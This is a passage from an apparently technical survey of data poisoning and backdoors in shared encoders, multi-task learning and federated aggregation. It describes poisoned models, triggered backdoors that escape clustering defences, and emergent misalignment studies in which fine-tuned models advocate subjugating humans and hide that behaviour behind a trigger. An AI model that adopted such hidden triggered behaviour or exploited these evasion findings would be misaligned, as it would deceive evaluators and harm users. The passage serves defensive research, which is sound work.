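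The backdoor is most effective in the encoder, as one would expect, since the encoder is the part that first turns sound into features. But protecting the encoder alone doesn't stop the attack, which succeeded 91.0% of the time on both tasks when the encoder was clean and frozen and the other two parts were exposed. The last two emotion figures are close to one in six, the rate at which random guessing among six emotions would give "angry".

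In the fifth row, a click in the recording changed the poisoned encoder's features on every task. The change was largest for transcription, where the cosine similarity between the features with and without the click fell to 0.62. After the connector had trained on clean data, its outputs with and without the click were almost identical for transcription, gender and age. For emotion, where the encoder's features had changed less than for transcription, the connector's outputs still differed slightly, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, and the backdoor survived.

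Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean training erases a backdoor when the attacker's label clearly contradicts the recording, as a false transcription does and an "angry" label on an ambiguous voice does not. They did not vary the ambiguity to test this. Their result concerns reuse for the same task, so it complements rather than contradicts the work of Zhang and colleagues. The systems also differ, since Zhang and colleagues trained only a classification head after the encoder, while Fortier and colleagues retrained a three-layer connector and adapted the language model.

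Sharing an encoder can also make poisoned examples harder to find. A common defence groups the features of all training examples with the same label into two clusters, on the assumption that the poisoned examples will form one of them. With the speech encoder's features, neither cluster isolated the poisoned examples on any of the four tasks. On every task except gender, the clusters separated men from women instead. The backdoor was a minor feature because the encoder held so much other information about the recordings. With four clusters, one did contain the poisoned examples, but Fortier and colleagues found that number by trial and error, and a defender would not know which cluster to remove. On the emotion task, for example, another cluster consisted mostly of people saying the same sentence.

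### Wrong answers that change general behaviour

Those experiments test for one planted output. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a broader change after training on a narrow task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some advocated subjugating humans, for example, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

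In the controls, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so coding data alone were not responsible. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not have it either when the requests said the code was for a computer security class. The responses in that control were essentially the same as in the original data, so the difference came from the apparent intention behind them. A model trained to comply with harmful requests gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions than the insecure-code model.

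In another version, the training code was insecure only when the request contained a trigger. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code when the trigger was present and almost none otherwise, so a standard test without the trigger would miss the damage.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later produced the effect with other kinds of wrong data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. It appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters. It also appeared with both full fine-tuning and a rank-one LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, so spread doesn't require a large change to the weights.

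Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and again found misaligned behaviour elsewhere. When they mixed correct and incorrect answers within one area, misalignment appeared once the share of incorrect answers reached 25% to 75%, depending on the area. These shares are far higher than the 1% of poisoned examples in PoisonForge.

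To look for a mechanism, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and decreasing it in the fine-tuned models made them less common. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation. It suggests that fine-tuning on wrong answers can strengthen a general character that the model learned in pretraining, which then affects its answers on every subject.

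A few hundred correct examples also restored normal behaviour, even when they came from a different area. Clean data can therefore undo this kind of spread as well as prevent it, although some internal change may remain that doesn't show in the model's answers.

### Tasks at right angles

Another possible explanation for containment is that different tasks change different weights. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, provide some evidence from model merging, which combines separately fine-tuned models without training them together. The change that fine-tuning makes to the weights for task t is its task vector, and merging adds these vectors to the pretrained weights:

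$$\Delta\theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(t)}-\theta_{\text{pre}},\qquad \theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda\sum_{t}\Delta\theta^{(t)}$$

In the image classifiers tested, task vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity close to zero, while vectors from separate training runs on the same task had a similarity of about 0.55. Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored model with five clean ones and measured how often the backdoor still worked on the attacker's own task.

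| Attack and attacker's dataset | Clean models trained on the same task | Clean models trained on five other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised trigger, CIFAR100 | 34.9% | 99.9% |
| Optimised trigger, ImageNet100 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Simple trigger, CIFAR100 | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Simple trigger, ImageNet100 | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The design of the attack mattered more than the angle between the tasks. The first row fits the idea that tasks with perpendicular vectors don't overwrite a backdoor, but the simple trigger almost never survived, however different the other tasks were. When the attacker combined several versions of that attack and kept only the weight changes whose signs agreed across versions, the combined attack succeeded 100% of the time in both settings.

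The optimised trigger is also a poor test of how poison survives, because it exploits weaknesses already in the pretrained model. Pawlak and colleagues found that it works even when every merged model is clean. In the mixed merge, the attacker's task contributes only one of six vectors, each scaled to a fifth of its size. The merged model is therefore closer to the pretrained one on that task, and its accuracy on CIFAR100 is 67% instead of 89%. This closeness may explain much of the trigger's success.

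The experiment measures whether other tasks weaken a backdoor, not whether the backdoor harms them. Those are different questions even in the linear case. For a small change Δθ, the effect on the output of another task is approximately

$$f_j(\theta+\Delta\theta)-f_j(\theta)\approx\nabla_\theta f_j\cdot\Delta\theta$$

Damage to task j depends on how sensitive its output is to the weight change from poisoning. That change can affect the output even if it is perpendicular to everything task j learned in fine-tuning. A small change can also have broad effects, as shown by the rank-one adapters that produce broad misalignment. In a more relevant result from the same study, adding the weight change from a backdoor on one dataset strengthened a backdoor on another, though less than when both came from the same dataset.

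### Competing explanations

The experiments differ in many ways at once, which leaves several explanations for why some damage spread and some did not.

| Explanation | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Clean examples from other tasks confine the damage | Tested by Zhang and colleagues, who added correction tasks, but only in small models and with a known trigger |
| A distinctive task or trigger confines the damage | Partly tested by Betley and colleagues, who made insecure code depend on a trigger |
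| Damage spreads when the errors imply a general trait | Tested by Betley and colleagues with the security-class control, and supported by direct changes to the persona feature |
| Damage spreads between similar tasks | Observed by Abad and colleagues, who did not vary similarity separately from the amount of poison |
| Narrow measurements miss the damage | Not tested on the models in PoisonForge |

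A distinctive trigger or instruction cannot by itself keep the damage from spreading. The trigger in the film reviews was as distinctive as the instruction to write a poem, yet it affected unrelated classifiers. The training data for the sentiment backdoor contained no other tasks, whereas PoisonForge included 20. Betley and colleagues' triggered version also included secure code for requests without the trigger, so it cannot separate the effect of a distinctive trigger from the effect of these counterexamples.

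The idea of a general trait would explain why PoisonForge found so little spread and the misalignment studies found so much. Mentioning Guatemala in a poem reveals little about the writer's character, but giving a user flawed code without a warning suggests carelessness or malice. This idea does not explain the sentiment backdoor, whose trigger moved features to a place where any new head would misclassify them, so damage probably spreads by more than one route.

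The studies also differ in the amount of poison, which limits direct comparison. PoisonForge used ten poisoned examples, while the misalignment studies mostly used thousands, with no other tasks mixed in. To separate the explanations, an experiment could keep PoisonForge's 1,000 clean examples, replace the planted country names with harmful advice, and then increase the number of poisoned examples from ten. A second version could remove only the clean tasks.

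Either experiment would need a broader measure of spillover than a word search. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature could become more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, even though answers to their open questions showed no misalignment at that level. A model can therefore change internally before its test answers change. Sun and colleagues have released their training pipeline, so other researchers could recreate the poisoned models and ask them the same open questions.

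## Estimating shared structure when some tasks are arbitrary

The experiments described so far measured how particular errors and attacks affected particular models. Statisticians have instead tried to bound the damage the worst possible data could do. Their bounds also cover attacks that nobody has tried, but most hold only for linear models and closely related ones.

### The contamination model

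Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, assume K tasks with n examples each. An adversary picks at most a fraction ε < 1/2 of the tasks and replaces their data with anything. The adversary may study the clean data first and coordinate the false data across tasks. The uncontaminated tasks are related but not identical, and the learner does not know which tasks they are.

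The goal is to estimate the parameters of every clean task accurately, but researchers disagree about whether accuracy on outlier tasks should count too. Duan and Wang (2023), whose estimator most of this work builds on, averaged the error over all tasks in the published version of their paper. Tian, Li and Avella Medina object that an average that includes contaminated tasks means little. They are right about fabricated data, which have no true model to recover. But an outlier task may also come from a children's hospital with correct labels, which needs a good model as much as any other hospital.

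### Nearby parameters or a common encoder

As in the earlier linear examples, a_k denotes the coefficients of task k, and d is the number of measurements. Theorists use two definitions of related tasks.

- With nearby parameters, the coefficients of every clean task lie within a distance h of some common centre c.
- With a common encoder, a_k = B_k w_k, where B_k has r columns and r is much smaller than d. The spaces spanned by the clean tasks' encoders all lie within h of a central one. When h is zero, all clean tasks share one encoder B.

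A task can be an outlier under one definition but not the other. The table compares four tasks with a clean task whose coefficients are (1, 0).

| Labels | Coefficients | Distance from (1, 0) | Angle from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% flipped at random | (0.6, 0) | 0.4 | 0° |
| All inverted | (−1, 0) | 2 | 0° |
| Second measurement added | (1, 1) | 1 | 45° |
| Only the second measurement | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 90° |

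The task with inverted labels is the most distant in the table, but it fits a common encoder perfectly. A learner that assumes a common encoder therefore tolerates more kinds of labelling error, but it has to estimate r directions instead of one centre.

### Shrinking each task towards a centre

The simplest test problem has no labels. Each example in task k is a_k plus independent noise of variance 1 in each of the d measurements, and the goal is to estimate a_k. With d = 100 and n = 400 examples per task, the average of one task's examples has an error of about √(d/n) = 0.5. If 100 clean tasks had identical coefficients, averaging across all of them would reduce the error to 0.05. But one outlier with large enough values could move that average anywhere.

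Duan and Wang's estimator fits all tasks and a centre together:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_K,\,c}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(L_k(a_k)+\lambda\,\lVert a_k-c\rVert\Big)$$

Using the distance rather than its square in the penalty is important because it limits each task's pull on the centre to λ. With a squared penalty, the pull would grow with distance, so the furthest task would pull hardest.

In *Robust Multi-Task Learning for Principal Component Analysis*, Liu and Weng (2026) derive the form of the solution to a closely related problem, and it carries over to this one. If a task's own average lies within λ of the centre, its estimate is the centre. Otherwise, its estimate is its own average shifted by λ towards the centre. The centre minimises a sum of Huber losses, which grow quadratically with the distance between a task's average and the centre up to λ, and linearly beyond that.

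Suppose nine clean tasks each have an average of 0, the tenth has an average of 100, and λ is 1. A squared penalty puts the centre at the ordinary mean, 10. With the unsquared penalty, the outlier pulls with a force of 1, and the nine clean tasks balance it at a centre of 1/9, or about 0.11. Moving the outlier to a million would leave the centre unchanged.

The penalty also limits how much joint training can increase a task's error. The tenth task's estimate is 99, only λ away from its own average, so an unusual but genuine task keeps a model close to the one it would learn alone. In the 100-measurement problem, λ has to be about as large as the single-task error of 0.5, so a task's error could at worst roughly double, from 0.5 to 1. The guarantees in these papers of doing no worse than single-task training hold up to a constant factor like this one, and often a logarithmic factor too.

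With λ of this size, the error of every clean task is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{nK}}+\min\Big(h,\sqrt{\frac dn}\Big)+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

The first term is the sampling error from all the tasks together, the second is the error from differences between clean tasks, and the third is the error from contamination. The method does not require the values of h or ε.

### Why distances hide a coordinated attack

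Duan and Wang also proved that no method can reduce the contamination error below the order of ε/√n. The averages of clean tasks vary by about 1/√n along any single direction, so an adversary can shift a share ε of the tasks by that much almost undetectably, which moves the overall mean by ε/√n. With d = 100, n = 400 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.005, while the contamination term of their estimator is 0.05, larger by a factor of √d.

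The factor comes from measuring distance in all directions at once. Noise in 100 measurements adds up, so a clean task's average typically lies 0.5 from the centre, though it is off by only about 0.05 in any one direction. If λ is 0.5 and a tenth of the tasks all pull the same way, the centre moves by about 0.1 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.056. A smaller λ does not help, because it weakens the opposing pull of the clean tasks in the same proportion.

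Tian, Li and Avella Medina proved in July 2026 that changing the penalty would not remove the problem. Their results cover several families of methods in the same test problem:

- Estimators that shrink tasks towards a centre have a worst-case contamination error of at least the order of ε√(d/n), for a broad class of penalties that includes several non-convex ones. This holds even when all clean tasks are identical.
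- Methods that score each task for suspiciousness, drop those with the highest scores and average the rest face the same limit. Some of these methods compare each task with a trusted clean dataset, and the limit applies to them too.
- Many methods penalise the whole table of coefficients, for example to make all tasks use the same few measurements. Others split the table into a shared part and a part for each task. Both have an error of order √(d/n), the single-task rate, even with no bad tasks, if a fixed share of the coefficients is clearly different from zero.

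These theorems describe how the error grows with d, but they don't predict its size well in any one dataset. For example, the bound for outlier scoring multiplies ε√(d/n) by a constant of about 0.056.

How much the gap matters in practice depends on the number of tasks. The next table adds the sampling error to each version of the contamination error, with d, n and ε as before. It ignores constants and assumes the clean tasks are identical.

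| Number of tasks | Sampling error | Total with ε√(d/n) | Total with ε/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

Closing the gap would cut the total error by a little under half with 100 tasks and by more than a factor of five with 10,000, because adding tasks reduces the sampling error but not the error from contamination.

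### Filtering task gradients

The method that Tian, Li and Avella Medina propose looks for a single direction along which the tasks vary too much. It runs gradient descent, and each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of every task's loss at the current parameters.
2. Estimate how much these gradients should vary by chance. Each task has n examples, so the spread of gradients within a task gives an estimate. The method averages these estimates over tasks that roughly agree with one another.
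3. Find the direction along which the gradients' actual variance exceeds the expected variance by most.
4. If the excess is above a threshold, take the share ε of tasks that lie furthest out along that direction and remove one of them at random, favouring the most extreme. Then return to step 3 with the remaining tasks.
5. When no direction shows too much variance, average the remaining gradients and update the parameters.

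Suppose the adversary places 10% of the tasks at one point, 0.5 from the true centre. Clean tasks are typically about as far from the centre, so a distance score cannot identify the poisoned ones. But along the line from the centre to that point, the variance across tasks is about 0.025, ten times the 1/400 expected from noise, so the filter starts removing the poisoned tasks.

To avoid the filter, the adversary has to shift the mean by less. If a share ε of the tasks shifts the mean by s, each of those tasks must move by s/ε, which adds about s²/ε to the variance. In the simplest case, the threshold allows an excess variance of about ε/n, so s can be at most about ε/√n, the same order as the lower bound.

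Each task also gets its own model. At every step, if the task's own gradient is close to the shared gradient, the task uses the shared one. Otherwise, it uses its own gradient, moved a fixed distance towards the shared one. This is the shrinkage rule of Duan and Wang's estimator, applied to gradients, and it again keeps each task's error at or below the order of the single-task error.

The guarantee assumes that each task's loss curves upwards in every direction near its minimum, at a rate within fixed limits. It also assumes that extreme gradients are about as rare as under a normal distribution and that training starts close enough to the solution. The filter takes ε as an input, unlike Duan and Wang's estimator. Under these assumptions, the method matches the best possible error up to logarithmic factors whenever each task has at least about as many examples as parameters, and in some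 other cases.

Differences between clean tasks reduce the benefit of filtering. If the clean tasks' gradients differ from their average by a root-mean-square distance h, the error in the centre includes a term of order √ε·h, which Tian, Li and Avella Medina prove no method can avoid. A small group of tasks far from the others may be genuine, in which case the average should include them, or planted. With ε = 0.1 and h = 0.16, this term is 0.05, as large as the contamination error that filtering was meant to remove.

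### Filtering in experiments

Tian, Li and Avella Medina simulated 40 linear regression tasks with 50 examples and 50 measurements each. In a fifth of the tasks, they reversed the coefficients, tripled their size and shifted the inputs. The table shows the average error in estimating the clean tasks' coefficients, which they made identical, moderately different or very different across tasks.

| Method | Identical | Moderately different | Very different |
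|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering with estimated variance | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.62 |
| An earlier filter, using medians of group means | 0.21 | 1.25 | 2.85 |
| Duan and Wang | 0.39 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Median of each coefficient's gradient | 0.41 | 1.44 | 3.21 |
| Each task alone | 1.87 | 1.90 | 2.04 |
| Plain average | 13.06 | 13.12 | 13.35 |

The new method is best or nearly best in every column. The earlier filter and the median learn one model for all tasks, so they do badly when the tasks differ.

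For identical clean tasks, the error in the centre was 0.18 with filtering and 0.39 with Duan and Wang's estimator. The formulas without constants or smaller terms give 0.19 and 0.36. Such close agreement must be partly luck, but the formulas show that much of the error came from sampling, which is why the improvement was about twofold and not sevenfold (√50). The false tasks were also easy to spot. A coordinated attack that places them at an ordinary distance would be a harder test, and the theory predicts that filtering has its largest advantage there.

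The second test used smartphone recordings from 30 volunteers and treated each volunteer as a separate task. The model had to distinguish sitting from five other activities using 100 features, and it trained on a fifth of the recordings. In the corrupted tasks, the researchers flipped the labels and distorted the features. The figures are error rates on the clean tasks.

| Method | No corrupted tasks | 5% | 10% | 25% |
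|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering with estimated variance | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Squared penalty towards a centre | 1.9% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Duan and Wang | 3.1% | 7.0% | 15.4% | 17.2% |
| Each task alone | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Plain average | 3.7% | 4.8% | 7.9% | 14.9% |

Filtering lost little accuracy. Duan and Wang's estimator did worse than the squared penalty throughout and, despite its safeguard, worse than training each task alone once 5% of the tasks were corrupted. This is probably because its guarantee did not apply. The dataset has about 10,300 recordings, so a fifth of one volunteer's share is roughly 70, too few to determine 100 weights. The choice of λ may also have contributed, since the safeguard works only if λ is not too large.

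### Measurements that barely vary

Duan and Wang's theory assumes that the inputs are well conditioned, meaning that they vary substantially in every direction. Kim (2026), in *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds*, points out how much the bound on the squared error depends on this assumption. The bound contains a factor of 1/ρ², where ρ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_k across all tasks, and Σ_k is the average of x xᵀ over the inputs of task k. If one measurement has a mean square of only 0.01, this factor is at least 10,000. If a task has fewer examples than measurements, ρ is zero and the bound is infinite.

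For prediction, much of this difficulty is artificial. If a hospital almost never orders a certain test, its data cannot determine the weight on that test, but the weight also hardly affects its predictions. Kim therefore measures disagreement with the centre by its effect on predictions and replaces Duan and Wang's penalty with

$$\lambda\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_{ki}^\top(a_k-c)\big)^2}$$

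This is λ times the root-mean-square difference between the predictions of a_k and c on the task's inputs. A difference in a weight that the task never uses adds nothing to this term. The problem remains convex, and λ depends only on d, n and a multiplier that cross-validation can set.

The size of the benefit from sharing depends on a balancedness constant, written ν here. It is the smallest number for which Σ_k is at most ν times the average of the clean tasks' matrices, in every direction and for every task. If all hospitals measure the same things to the same extent, ν is 1. If only half of the clean tasks have informative inputs, of the same kind, ν is 2. The mean squared error of a clean task's predictions is then at most of the order

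$$\frac{\nu d}{nK}+\min\Big(\nu h^2,\frac dn\Big)+\nu^2\varepsilon^2\frac dn$$

This result holds when ν is no larger than about 1/ε or K. For any ν, the error stays within a logarithmic factor of d/n, the rate for training each task alone. Kim's estimator thus keeps this safeguard in cases where Duan and Wang's theory gives no useful bound. The √d gap remains, because the square root of the last term in its error bound is still proportional to ε√(d/n).

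An attacker can exploit the definition of ν because it includes the outlier tasks. If a measurement is always zero at the clean hospitals but takes large values in the attacker's task, ν is infinite, and the theorem does not guarantee that the clean tasks benefit from sharing. Kim suggests a diagnostic that would flag such a task before training by comparing each task's inputs with the average over all tasks.

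### From separate fits to a common encoder

Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, describe their work as the first to study a common encoder when a few tasks are contaminated. Their clean tasks may have slightly different encoders and coefficients of different sizes. The paper proposes two methods. One fits all tasks jointly with a penalty, and has no guarantee of running in a reasonable time. The other, which they call the spectral method, is fast and has four steps:

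1. Fit each task separately and put the coefficient vectors side by side in a matrix.
2. Shorten the longest vectors, a share equal to the assumed upper limit on ε, to the length of the longest one left.
3. Take the r main directions of the matrix, by a singular value decomposition, as the columns of the encoder B, and fit a head w_k for each task.
4. Refit each task's full coefficients with an unsquared penalty on their distance from B w_k.

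Step 2 removes the extra influence that tasks gain from having large labels. In the earlier example of encoder bias, 5% of tasks with coefficients (1, 10) turned the encoder by 83 degrees. Shortening those coefficients to length 1 would reduce the rotation to 0.3 degrees.

Step 4 is the safeguard. It works as in Duan and Wang's estimator, except that each task's coefficients move towards the encoder's prediction for that task instead of a common centre. The refitted coefficients end up at B w_k if the encoder suits the task, and otherwise stay within a limited distance of the task's own fit.

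Even after shortening, outliers can displace a genuine feature. Suppose the clean tasks all have coefficients of length 1, spread evenly over r directions. Each direction gets (1 − ε)/r of the total weight. Outliers that all point in one new direction give it a weight of ε, which exceeds the weight of each genuine direction once ε is above 1/(r + 1). With five features, 17% of the tasks would be enough to push one feature out of the encoder. The theorem is stricter and requires ε to be below a small constant divided by r, or lower if some clean tasks have much larger coefficients than others.

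The next table shows the two methods' error rates for 1,000 tasks with d = 100, n = 400 and r = 5. The values omit constants and are calculated assuming that the clean tasks share one encoder exactly and have coefficients of length about 1. Training each task alone gives an error rate of 0.5.

| Share of outlier tasks | Spectral method | Joint penalised fit | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
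| 0 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

Without outliers, the spectral method achieves the best possible rate. With 10% of the tasks contaminated, both methods are only guaranteed to match single-task training. The lower bound does not rule out an error about a third as large, but it does not prove that any method can achieve it.

The contamination term in the spectral method's guarantee is √(εr), which more data per task does not reduce. At n = 400, the guarantee improves on single-task training only when ε is below about 2.5%. With ten times as much data, this limit falls to about 0.25%, because single-task training becomes more accurate. For the joint fit, the limit is about 3% regardless of n.

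### Keeping the outliers' directions as well

*Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (Huang, Feng and Ying, 2025) introduces RAS, which avoids the competition between directions by keeping every direction whose singular value exceeds a threshold set by the expected noise. Outliers can then add directions to the encoder but cannot push out a genuine feature strong enough to pass the threshold. RAS does not need r or ε as inputs, and it drops the shortening step, which can damage clean tasks when the outliers have small coefficients.

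In exchange, the encoder becomes larger. If the outliers' coefficients span r_out directions, it has up to r + r_out columns, and each task has that many head weights to fit. The main term in a clean task's error is then √(k/n), where k is at most

$$\min\big(r+r_{\text{out}},\ r+\varepsilon K,\ d\big)$$

The theory requires only that ε is below 1, which does not ensure any benefit from sharing. With 100 tasks, of which 10 are outliers, and five genuine features, k is at most 15. For n = 400, the main term is 0.19, well below the single-task error of 0.5. With 1,000 tasks and the same ε, an attacker can arrange the 100 outliers to cover all 100 directions, which returns the bound to 0.5. The method then relies on its last step, the same safeguard that Tian, Gu and Feng use. For a fixed share of outliers, adding tasks can therefore make the guarantee worse, because it also adds outliers.

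Huang and colleagues tested RAS in a simulation with 100 tasks, 150 examples per task, 80 measurements and 10 genuine features. The contaminated tasks' coefficients were ten times as large as those of the clean tasks and lay in 10 other directions. RAS beat single-task training at every level of contamination from 0 to 80% of the tasks, and its error rose only mildly. It did about as well without the final safeguard, so the learned encoder must have been good.

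The spectral method of Tian, Gu and Feng was given the true r and ε in the same simulation. Without its final safeguard step, its error rose well above that of single-task training once about 10% of the tasks were outliers. With that step, it performed about the same as single-task training, which is direct evidence that the step protects tasks from a bad encoder.

The 80% figure depends on the outliers having a simple structure, which a capable attacker would have no reason to give them. A genuine second group of tasks, such as children's hospitals, might well occupy a few directions of its own, and RAS would then keep the features of both groups.

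A larger encoder also makes a new task harder to learn. If the outliers had added ten directions, a hospital that joined later would have to fit 15 head weights instead of five. The bound for such a task assumes at least about as many examples as measurements, so it does not cover few-shot adaptation.

### An encoder learned without labels

Some encoders are learned from the inputs alone. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the r directions along which a dataset varies most. Liu and Weng study the case where each task has its own dataset, the clean tasks have similar main directions, and the outlier tasks may contain any data.

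They represent each task's directions by a projection matrix, which maps any input onto the space those directions span. They then shrink these matrices towards a common centre with the same unsquared penalty as Duan and Wang. Every projection matrix has the same overall size, √r, so an outlier cannot gain influence through large values. For ε up to a quarter, the theory bounds the error of every clean task. Differences between the clean tasks add error of at most the order of the single-task error. The bound also contains a bias that adding tasks does not reduce, unless the data have a certain symmetry.

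Like the other penalty-based methods, this first procedure has an unfavourable dimension factor in its contamination error. A second procedure removes the factor by choosing the centre according to matrix depth, which measures how central a candidate matrix is among the observed ones. This seems consistent with the negative results of Tian, Li and Avella Medina, because the second procedure improves the error by changing how the centre is found, not the penalty. They describe depth-based estimators in general as statistically optimal but computationally intractable, so the second procedure may be hard to use when there are many measurements.

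Wrong labels cannot distort an encoder that never uses labels. But the directions of greatest variation are not necessarily the ones that predict a diagnosis, so ignoring the labels may reduce accuracy even when every label is right.

### Small tasks, deep networks and bad majorities

Both spectral methods for a common encoder begin by fitting each task separately, and Huang and colleagues assume that every task has somewhat more examples than measurements. The hospitals in the first section, with 25 cases and 100 measurements each, do not meet this condition, and neither do few-shot image tasks. The theory is therefore weakest for tasks with little data, which would benefit most from a shared encoder.

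Most of these theorems do not cover deep encoders. Tian, Gu and Feng extend their guarantees to generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, and to some non-linear regression models. The filtering theory requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, and even a linear encoder with separate heads violates this condition. Doubling the encoder's features and halving all the heads leaves every prediction unchanged, so the loss is flat along that path. The filter can still process the gradients or updates of a deep network, as robust aggregators do in federated learning, but this guarantee would not apply.

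The contamination model also assumes that errors fill whole tasks, so it does not cover wrong labels scattered across every task. If these errors are random, they need not be a problem, because they only shrink a task's coefficients, and the common-encoder theory allows clean tasks to have coefficients of different lengths. Systematic errors are more serious. If all hospitals record mild cases as healthy, every task contains the same mistake, and comparing tasks cannot expose it. Tian, Li and Avella Medina mention 2026 work by Aliakbarpour and colleagues that allows corruption both of whole groups of data and within each group, but that work estimates averages, not predictive models.

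When most tasks are bad, a method that looks for a majority can pick the wrong group. Suppose that 60% of the tasks have coefficients (0, 1) and 40% have (1, 0). A learner cannot tell from the data which group is clean, and a centre-based method would favour the larger one. RAS can work even when more than half the tasks are bad because it keeps both directions and uses each task's own labels to choose between them. A learner that needs to know which tasks to trust, for example to decide what a new hospital should copy, would need outside information such as a small set of verified tasks.

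## Robust aggregation of encoder updates from untrusted participants

In federated learning, the server must limit the damage from bad tasks without seeing any data. As in FedRep, each of K participants holds one task, keeps its head w_k private and sends only an update to the shared encoder B. Up to f = εK participants are Byzantine, so the server replaces FedRep's plain average with a robust aggregator.

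### What a robust aggregator guarantees

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed the definition that Toso and colleagues later used for encoders. Let u_1, …, u_K be the updates. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates at all and any group S of K − f participants,

$$\big\lVert F(u_1,\dots,u_K)-\bar u_S\big\rVert^2\ \le\ \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{K-f}\sum_{k\in S}\lVert u_k-\bar u_S\rVert^2$$

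where ū_S is the group's average. The honest participants form one such group, so the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. If the honest participants all send the same update, the rule must return exactly that update.

Four common rules meet this definition:

- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. It drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest.
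- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
- Krum returns one of the updates unchanged, choosing the one with the smallest total squared distance to its K − f nearest neighbours, itself included.

Suppose four honest participants send 1, 2, 3 and 6 for some parameter, and an attacker sends 100. The plain average is 22.4. With f = 1, the trimmed mean drops 1 and 100 and returns 3.67, close to the honest average of 3. The attacker does slightly more damage by sending −100, because the trimmed mean then drops −100 and the honest 6 and returns 2. Whatever the attacker sends, the result stays between 2 and 3.67.

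Allouah and colleagues introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which is applied before any of these rules. It replaces each update with the average of its K − f nearest neighbours, again including itself. In the example with 100, all four honest values become 3, and the trimmed mean returns 3. Mixing can also make the result worse. If the attacker sends −1, the trimmed mean returns 2 without mixing but 1.83 with it, because −1 is closer than the honest 6 to both 1 and 2, so it replaces 6 in their averages.

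The next table gives the values of κ that Allouah and colleagues proved for each rule, with five Byzantine participants. Smaller is better.

| Rule | 55 participants: alone, then with mixing | 505 participants: alone, then with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.74, then 1.39 | 0.06, then 0.08 |
| Geometric median | 4.9, then 4.8 | 4.1, then 0.41 |
| Krum | 6.7, then 6.1 | 6.1, then 0.56 |
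| Lower limit for any rule | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Without mixing, the guarantees for Krum and the geometric median hardly improve as attackers become rarer. Mixing makes κ shrink roughly in proportion to f/K, which is the best possible order. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) generalises the mixing step and proposes a version with a better guarantee.

Mixing compares every pair of updates, so its computation grows with the square of K but only linearly with the number of parameters. Allouah and colleagues contrast this with spectral methods, which include the gradient filter. The difference matters for encoders with millions of parameters.

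### An unusual hospital or an attacker

The lower limit in the table comes from the following argument. Suppose up to two of ten participants are attackers, and eight participants send 0 while two send 1. If the two who send 1 are the attackers, all the honest updates are 0, so the rule must return 0 by definition. But those two could be honest children's hospitals, with two attackers among the other eight. The honest average is then 0.25, but the rule still returns 0 because it receives the same ten numbers. In general, the same argument shows that κ cannot be below f/(K − 2f).

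The resulting error persists throughout training. Let G² be an upper limit on the variance of the honest participants' gradients, whatever the current parameters. Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a robust aggregator reaches, within T rounds, a point where

$$\lVert\nabla L_{\text{honest}}\rVert^2\ \le\ 4\kappa G^2+\frac{C}{T}$$

where L_honest is the average loss of the honest participants and C depends on the starting point. More rounds remove the second term but leave the first. More data doesn't remove it either if the participants' tasks really differ. No algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of εG², which is the counterpart of the √ε·h limit in the statistical theory.

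Allouah and colleagues tested the rules by training one common model to recognise handwritten digits with 17 participants, four of them Byzantine. The honest participants had very different mixes of digits. The table shows the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, which somewhat overstates performance. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Attackers flip labels: alone, then with mixing | Worst of five attacks: alone, then with mixing |
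|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 36.9%, then 94.8% | 27.5%, then 79.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 33.3%, then 93.4% | 19.5%, then 75.2% |
| Geometric median | 93.9%, then 94.2% | 57.9%, then 75.3% |
| Krum | 12.8%, then 93.1% | 10.2%, then 70.1% |

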